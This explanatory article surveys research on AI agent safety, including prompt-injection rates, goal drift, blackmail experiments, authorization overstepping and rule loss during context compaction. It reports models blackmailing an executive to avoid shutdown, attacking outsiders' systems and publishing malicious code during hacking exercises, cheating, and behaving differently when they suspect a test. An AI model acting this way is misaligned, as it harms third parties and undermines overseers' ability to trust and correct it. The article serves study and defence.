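Training has reduced the risk of prompt injection a good deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 randomly chosen attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose at random. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

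Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. These figures may come from a different Gray Swan test. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The reported 63% is well below that, which suggests that some test cases were much harder to attack than others.

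Progress has been uneven from model to model, and companies' summaries can obscure that. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly in the card under a reassuring headline. Both can be true because the card covers several tests, and Mythos 5 ranked between two earlier models on safety in coding and computer use. Simula's researchers found similar declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

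Comparing companies is even harder. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't break them down by kind of agent or show how repeated attempts affected them, and Google's card for Gemini 3 reported only improvements relative to earlier models. All three companies have released newer models since.

These rates measure how often an agent carried out a stranger's instruction. They don't cover false statements that contain no instruction, such as the line saying the company withdrew its email rule in June. Whether an agent acts on that line depends on how much weight it gives the source.

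### Whether agents weigh sources by reliability

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organizations. They compared each model's answers when the tables had no source and when each was attributed to an invented one, such as a civil registry or a social media user. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences are a reasonable rough guide to reliability.

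Repetition overturned the models' preference for the government source. When two identical tables came from the same social media user and one conflicting table came from a government agency, every model favoured the repeated claim. The repetition added no evidence, but it shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points. When the two identical tables came from different social media users, the shift was 34 points. When the researchers listed both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered much more than the number of sources supporting it.

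Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first, so current agents may do better. But agents can easily create this kind of repetition themselves. If the office agent reads a false claim in a document, saves it in a note and later retrieves both, its context contains the claim twice, from a single source.

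*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more realistic task, in which 12 agents searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 preferred some sites to others, and they mostly agreed on which.

The preference often outweighed the quality of the result. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical agent chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Choosing the worse item isn't always a mistake, because a shop's reputation may indicate something about delivery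 or returns that the search result leaves out. But reliability can hardly explain why all 12 agents preferred Walmart and only two preferred Target.

To isolate the effect of the label, Song and colleagues swapped the site names and addresses on pairs of results and left the rest of the text unchanged. With every model, the same product did 19 to 65 percentage points better under the preferred shop's name. Hiding the names weakened the preferences but didn't remove them, probably because the descriptions also differ between sites.

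Training can easily create such a preference. The researchers invented shop names and trained three small models to choose the better of two products, with one shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. Before training, the models chose that shop about half the time when the products were equally good. Afterwards, they chose it in 70% to 75% of such pairs, because they had learned to use the name as a substitute for checking the product.

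Agents relied on the name more when information was missing. If a request set a price limit and the results gave no price, some agents reasoned that a favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling agents in the system message that the web address was unrelated to the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap worked, but it replaced one unsupported assumption with another.

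A label of origin can therefore change what an agent does, but the effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with that label. A label added by the harness is more reliable than one in the text itself, because the harness has a record of which file or address the text came from, while anyone can write "official notice" at the top of a page. The harness can also limit repetition by merging copies, as Schuster and colleagues did with their single table, although real copies are harder to match because they often differ in wording. The office agent would then receive the claim about the withdrawn rule once, followed by the names of the files that contain it.

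## How context sets an agent's goals and its sense of what is permitted

Three kinds of text in the office agent's context determine whether it sends the Halden contract. Priya's request gives it a goal, the contact record and the files describe the situation, and the email rule limits what it may do. In each row of this invented table, one of the three changes and the other two stay the same. We again assume that the agent follows its instructions perfectly.

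| What changes | New text | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Declines to send the contract and tells Priya why |
| Goal | Priya asks only whether Halden has signed | Opens the contract and answers her |
| Situation | Reyes has joined the company's legal team, and his contact record now gives a company address | Sends the contract |
| Permission | The system message exempts outside lawyers from the rule | Sends the contract |

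Decision theory has a compact way of writing this for an idealized agent:

```
a* = the action a in P with the highest value of  Σ_w p(w) U(a, w)
```

Suppose an agent chooses from a set P of permitted actions. For each action a, it multiplies the probability p(w) of each possible world w by the value U(a, w) of taking that action in that world, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest total. The goal shapes U, the description of the situation shapes p, and permission shapes P. Language models don't carry out this calculation, but it shows why it is hard to infer an agent's goals from its actions alone. An agent that attacks a stranger's server might value the damage, believe the server is part of an exercise, or think it has permission.

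### How a request becomes a working objective

People who give work to an agent usually specify the outcome but not the steps. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, for example by taking a serious step without approval. People post about what annoys them, so the count can't show how common this is. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

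An agent fills in steps that its instructions leave out, and each step can become a goal of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes an example in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a fictional company, and pursued a series of steps that the prompt didn't mention. It read that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for such software, and decided to publish malicious code under that name. It needed an email address to do that, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency.

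Over a long run, an agent may also move away from its objective, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system message of a simulated stock-trading task, then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model drifted to some degree, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns of action as the context lengthened. In 2026 Achyutha Menon and colleagues tested newer models on the trading task, and these mostly kept to their goals. But when the context began with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of the same models continued its drift.

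The agent's history seems to work like a set of examples, and it can also weaken the effect of a limit while the goal stays the same. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a user message as a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in context, 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, and 40% when three did.

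### Conflicts and threats

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested whether 16 models managing email at a fictional company would cause harm when given a reason to resist the people in charge. In one scenario the agent read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal and whether the agent faced replacement. Either condition was enough to make some models behave harmfully, but most models never caused harm when neither was present.

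Critics called the scenario contrived, and the researchers conceded much of this. They had deliberately closed off milder options, and the emails put the threat and the secret close together, which may have made blackmail stand out. If a model treats its context as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, it could produce blackmail because that seems to fit the story. The 96% figure therefore doesn't predict how an office agent would behave. Comparing the versions is more informative because everything else in the story stayed the same, although removing the threat also removes much of the plot.

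Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive more often when it concluded that the scenario was real. In a version where Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

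### Real systems that the models called simulated

The run in which Mythos 5 went looking for cryptocurrency took place on the real internet. It was one of seven runs, across four incidents, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. Every prompt gave the model a clear goal, but none specified which systems were in scope. Every prompt also said that the model had no internet access, which was false because a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

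Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Mythos 5 eventually published its package, and 15 outside machines installed it, probably all run by security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally called the environment a simulation throughout the run. Its conclusions about the same tool results depended on what came before them. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result in isolation, the copies judged 79% to come from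 real systems, but during the run the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also paused the record and asked the model about its situation. At one point it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. At those odds, an agent that weighs harm should stop if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as failing the exercise. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. When it had admitted that real harm was possible, this question led it in 56% of cases to insist that everything was simulated, and in only 7% to stop or limit its actions.

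To find out which beliefs affected behaviour, Anthropic changed the records and let the models continue from there.

| Model | Text the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs of a real server, such as certificate details | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise just as often, about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
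| Internal research model | An opening to its own reasoning that said the environment was real | It backed off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a business several years old | It engaged with the target in 67% of replays, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
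| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 recognized from the start that the company was real. It thought the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the company's name nearly matched its fictional target's. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but text about permission did. The internal model's behaviour depended on whether it thought its surroundings were real. Only a flat statement of fact deterred Mythos 5 from its route; weaker evidence changed what it wrote about the situation but not what it did. These findings come from replaying a few runs, with another model simulating the tool results, so the contrasts between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

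Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

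In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent resumed from, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

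All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the model's reasoning also supported the conclusion that let the task go on. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, but any human who uses Claude to write code might have one. They call this motivated reasoning, which is a reasonable name for the pattern, though they can't trace it to anything in the model's training.

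### When models suspect a test

A model's suspicions complicate the results of such tests. It might behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its surroundings are artificial, so nobody can get hurt, or better if it thinks someone is examining its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate the risk in real use. However, the attacks were out of scope even within the simulation.

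The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. A model can also have a low attack rate for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it didn't attack, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

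Telling a model that it is being tested can make it cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence only describes the situation, but a model could also take it as a hint that cheating isn't allowed.

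Anthropic has published figures on how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of what the model would have done without that awareness, or of whether the change was for the better.

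Reading a model's reasoning may help less with this problem in future. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Acting within the user's permission

Many agents can technically do far more than their users want. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented failures. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had acted without permission. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring approval from two people, which took a cloud service offline for about thirteen hours.

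Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed the authorization scope, meaning the actions the user has permitted. Each task has an authorization contract with three parts:

```
A = (I, C, O)
```

I is the user's instruction, C lists ways of completing the task, and O lists actions the agent isn't authorized to take. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any action in O, regardless of whether it finishes the task or anyone is harmed. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. One agent found the right fix but also posted some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

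The researchers started from 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and varied the field of work, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks. Software never blocked the forbidden action, and every task had a permitted way to finish. They ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged across configurations from 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (GLM 5.3). Among runs that completed the task, the rate was almost the same, at 19.1%.

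| Comparison | Overstepping rate | Overstepping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from the forbidden action (91 matched pairs of tasks) | With harm: 17.9% | Without harm: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | Malicious text: 17.6% | Ordinary pressure: 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. Every task in the benchmark is based on a known failure and puts some pressure on the agent, so the rate for everyday requests could be much lower. On the other hand, the benchmark misses any overstep that isn't on a task's list.

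The differences for reasoning effort and for harm could be due to chance. For single combinations of model and harness, the change in overstepping with more reasoning ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none of these changes was statistically reliable. Extra reasoning can't create permission that the user never gave, and it can let the agent justify crossing a limit, as Mythos 5 did. The harness made a difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

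The gap between ordinary pressure and malicious text is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and it was in the same direction for all four models. Training against prompt injection may explain it. A line in a document that orders the office agent to send a contract looks like an attack, while a colleague's message that Reyes is still waiting for the contract looks like part of the job, so the agent has to recognize for itself that the email rule still applies. However, the malicious texts were standard injections, and an attacker who kept adapting them might have succeeded more often.

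Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user, but this is only a correlation because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks probably make the limit easier to see, which would make an agent more likely to ask and less likely to overstep even if it didn't ask. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work (odds ratio 0.60), but those adjustments don't remove differences between tasks within a field. An experiment that required agents to ask in a random half of runs could show whether asking itself reduces overstepping. It probably does, since the simulated user refused every out-of-scope proposal, but real users may be slow to answer or may approve requests without reading them.

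### Whether context changes goals or only means

When added text leads an agent to do harm, the text may have changed the agent's goal or only how it pursues that goal. The difference matters for prevention because an agent that attacks only to complete its task should stop once it has an acceptable way to finish or give up, while one with a new goal might not.

An experiment can therefore give an agent a way to end its task. In one of the four incidents, the internal research model began attacking strangers' machines after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end the task, without penalty, if its environment had failed. When the replay started from the target's shutdown, the model quit within four turns every time, and when it started from the point where the model was debating whether its surroundings were real, the model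 quit within ten turns 40% of the time. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but the command didn't work, and it later broke into a stranger's machine. Neither model looks like an agent with an independent wish to attack, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents.

The blackmail experiments are harder to interpret. An agent with any goal has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't pursue the goal after it is shut down. It could therefore use blackmail to protect its goal even if no text mentions survival. But some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement and the company's plans did not conflict with their goal. To test whether survival was only a means to the goal, an experiment could guarantee that the replacement would pursue the same goal equally well. If an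 agent believed that and still resisted, it would seem either to value survival for its own sake or to be imitating stories in which machines fight to survive.

Mythos 5's attacks are also consistent with the pursuit of a task, and Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards that explanation. It remains unclear why evidence of real people had so little effect. Harm to them may have had little weight in U, or the probabilities the model wrote down may not have been the ones that guided its actions. Anthropic's tools for translating internal activity into text weakly support the second explanation. They detected a signal that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the model called it simulated, but these tools sometimes produce false readings. Offering Mythos 5 the same way out would be a useful test. If it quit, that would indicate that it had attacked to finish a task it had no permitted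 way to end. If it carried on, that would indicate that its drive to finish the task persists even when it has permission to stop.

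## What agents lose when a long context is shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), posted that the AI agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older context with a summary. She wrote that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

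That explanation is Yue's own, and outsiders can't check it without the summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she said that before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 that evening. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished its turn. She finally ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it there.

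### How compaction works

Compaction usually has four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and acts when they pass a threshold.
2. It sends the history to a model, often the agent's own, with a prompt asking for a summary.
3. It removes the older messages and puts the summary in their place, keeping a few parts word for word.
4. The agent continues from the new context.

The threshold for shortening the context can be well below the limit of the context window. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the guide to a tool for testing agents, gives a default of 90% of the window. Anthropic's *Compaction*, documentation from May 2026, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, which is 15% of a million-token window.

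Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the replacement in symbols, slightly simplified here:

```
before:  P + M_old + H + R
after:   P + M_new + R        where M_new = C(P, M_old, H, R)
```

P is the fixed prompt, M_old is the previous summary, H is the history since that summary, R is the most recent messages, and C is the summarizer. Later calls receive information from H only through the new summary, M_new. At the next compaction M_new becomes M_old, so a fact missing from one summary will be missing from the next unless the agent comes across it again.

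Harnesses differ in what they count as P and R. OpenClaw currently keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent messages by default. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, keeps the original task prompt and only the latest action with its result. Other harnesses keep only the system message, so the agent is left with the summarizer's description of the task.

The summary prompt influences what the model writes down. Anthropic's default prompt asks for whatever would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules, while the prompt in *RECAP* asks for constraints. Min and Chen collected 29 prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 asked for decisions or next steps.

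Developers can replace Anthropic's prompt with their own. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read, so a user can't check whether a rule is still in it.

### Other ways to make room

A harness can also free up space without writing a summary, or keep a copy of what the summary replaces.

| Method | What leaves the context | What happens to a rule the user typed earlier |
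|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Most of the history | It stays only if the summary states it |
| Clearing old tool results | The text of old results; the calls usually stay | It stays |
| Trimming | The oldest messages, apart from protected ones | It goes, unless it is in a protected message |
| Summarizing and saving the history to disk | The same as summarizing | The agent can recover it by opening the saved file |

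Clearing tool results is the least disruptive of these methods because it leaves the conversation intact. It can still remove a rule that the agent read in a file, such as a handbook page, but the call that opened the file usually remains, so the agent can open it again. UK AISI's tool keeps the last three results by default. Clearing results frees little space when most of the context is conversation, and a long enough task will still fill the context window.

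If the full history is saved to disk, an agent can in principle recover anything its summary leaves out. But if the summary omits a rule, the agent has no reason to open the saved file.

### The same request before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often agents break a rule after compaction. It opens with a case much like the office agent's, in which an assistant that is forbidden to email outsiders refuses to send a contract to an external lawyer, then sends it after a summary omits the rule.

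Each test in the benchmark follows the same pattern. The agent receives a rule, works through a series of harmless tasks, and then gets a request that it can't carry out without breaking the rule. Code inspects the agent's tool call to see whether it did so. Chen defines the rise in violations as:

```
Δ_decay = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])
```

Here v is the probability that model M breaks the rule, H is the history containing the rule, C(H) is that history after compaction, and r is the prohibited request. The request is the same in both terms, so the difference measures the effect of compaction.

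Chen tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, under seven conditions. Each model ran nine tasks three times per condition, which makes 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in total.

| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the rule | 47% |
| The full history was in context, with the rule visible | 0% |
| The harness compacted the history | 30% |
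| The harness compacted the history and re-inserted the rule | 0% |

The rate of rule-breaking after compaction averaged 30%, but ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never been given the rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look routine, but each figure is based on 27 episodes, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

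To find out whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained it. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These totals include episodes in which Chen tampered with the compaction, but when three judges rechecked 81 compaction episodes, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

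An experiment on GLM-5.1 is better evidence of cause, because Chen edited the summary directly. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from the summary, and never when it was put back into the same summary. The agent also never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so dilution among other text doesn't explain the result, at least at that length.

Five of the nine tasks involved ordinary organizational rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points on average. The other four involved safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by only 6 points. Models often refuse to break safety norms because of their training, so losing the written rule matters less. But a model can't know from training that a particular company forbids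 purchases above $100, so it depends on the written rule.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b. The agent was instructed to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. The researchers then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted the agent to resume but did not approve any deletions. It deleted email in 30 of the sessions.

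The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions, and in 75 of all 100. So the agent deleted email in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and 8% of those where it remained. This shows that the failure Yue described can happen without any instruction to be proactive, though it doesn't prove that her diagnosis was right.

### Swapping the summarizer and the agent

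In most harnesses, the same model writes the summary and then acts on it. A model might therefore have a low violation rate because it writes good summaries or because it acts cautiously even when the summary omits a rule. Chen separated these explanations by having each of three models continue from summaries written by each of the others. The table gives the share of runs that broke an organizational rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

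| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke the rule when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half of its runs when another model wrote them. Its low rate therefore came mostly from good summaries. Violation rates averaged over agents range from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summarizers, they range from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. The choice of summarizer thus matters about twice as much as the choice of agent, but Chen goes a bit too far in concluding that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent doesn't.

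An operator who has a cheaper model write the summaries therefore also changes which rules the agent keeps. Testing the agent and the summarizer separately could miss this.

### Why progress survives and prohibitions do not

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agents don't often fail on long tasks, even though compaction loses so much information. They ran agents on three demanding benchmarks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that can only be run, and training a small language model. They changed the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens but kept the harness the same.

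Changing the compaction threshold barely affected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction task at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The researchers made only two runs per task and setting, and the results on training a model were too noisy to interpret, so they could have missed small effects.

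None of the alternatives beat an ordinary summary. Saving the full history to disk barely changed the two newer models' scores on paper reproduction and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score to about 0.24. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on that task fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss.

The summaries preserved the rules much less reliably than the scores. The program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appear once, in the first user message, which this harness doesn't keep. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly told the models to include constraints that should persist. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted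 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. An agent's code and results are in files, so it can reread them after a compaction and work out how far it has got. A prohibition, such as a ban on using the internet, may exist only in the context, so the agent can't recover it by reading its source files. The agent also can't continue without knowing its progress, but it can keep working without the rules and may break them.

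Real coding sessions show a similar pattern. The researchers extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 sessions and checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. Overall, 81% survived. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch.

Training could make this better or worse. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents to write summaries as part of the task, because success depends on how good those summaries are. But if the reward measures only whether the agent finished, this kind of training gives a model little reason to include a rule that doesn't affect the score.

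### Losses over many summaries

The first summary lost about a third of the rules. If each later summary independently lost a third of those that remained, the share left after ten would be:

```
(2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017
```

If each summary lost rules independently, under 2% of the rules would survive ten summaries, but about 36% did. A rule that survives the first summary is much more likely than average to survive the second, probably because some models and some wordings preserve rules more consistently than others. For example, suppose half the rules are in runs where each summary loses 60% of the remaining rules, and half are in runs where each summary loses 3%. The first summary loses about 32% of the rules overall. After ten summaries, almost none are left in the first group and 74% are left in the second, for an average of 37%.

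Even the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 missing rules probably overstates how much a typical run loses over time. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so most runs that reached a tenth summary probably came from the two models that drop the most rules. It makes sense for operators to check the first summary closely, since a summarizer that drops a rule there is likely to perform poorly throughout.

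### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Losing a rule doesn't necessarily lead an agent to break it. Salle and colleagues followed 60 program-rebuilding runs in which agents had obeyed the rules up to the first compaction, and checked every rule after every summary. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary before the next one in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The difference could easily be chance. In real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 missing constraints that became relevant again and 26 of 137 surviving ones, but this difference is also inconclusive.

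Compaction can't be the main cause of cheating by Opus 4.6 either. Of its 12 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before the first compaction.

These rates look very different from Chen's 38%, but they measure something different. Chen's tests ask the agent to break the rule straight after compaction, whereas nobody asks the agent in the program-rebuilding task to go online, and an agent that is making good progress may never try. The 38% is a guide to what happens when a lost rule is tested, and most lost rules probably never are. But the office agent's email rule would be tested every time somebody asked the agent to write to an outsider.

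### Tight summaries and protected messages

Chen deliberately made the summaries short, which may exaggerate the problem. When summaries could run to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, which leaves hardly any room for both a task and a rule, 23% survived and violations rose to 28%. An operator who allows long summaries should therefore expect a violation rate well below the headline 30%.

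Real tasks are also harder because their histories are much longer than Chen's few thousand tokens. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history, and the summaries stayed about the same size. On records of agents using tools, summaries kept up to about 90% of rules from histories of 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two prompts. Rules stated near the end of the history were more likely to be kept, possibly because they were closer to the request for a summary.

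Across their main tests, the methods they compared kept only 17% of rules. Some of these contexts joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so it was somewhat reasonable for a summarizer to treat an old instruction as finished. But even for rules that came with real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. Salle and colleagues' figure of 81% comes from different sessions and summarizers, so the rate of loss depends on the product. Chen also tested the summarizer from LangMem, an existing software library, and agents then broke the rule in 95% of runs with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM.

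A rule in the system message is much safer. When Chen delivered the same rules by different routes, compaction raised violations by 50 points for a user instruction, 45 for a saved note and 33 for a tool result, but did not raise them for a system message. This result is close to true by definition, since the harness never summarizes the system message. The protection only helps an operator who can write that message.

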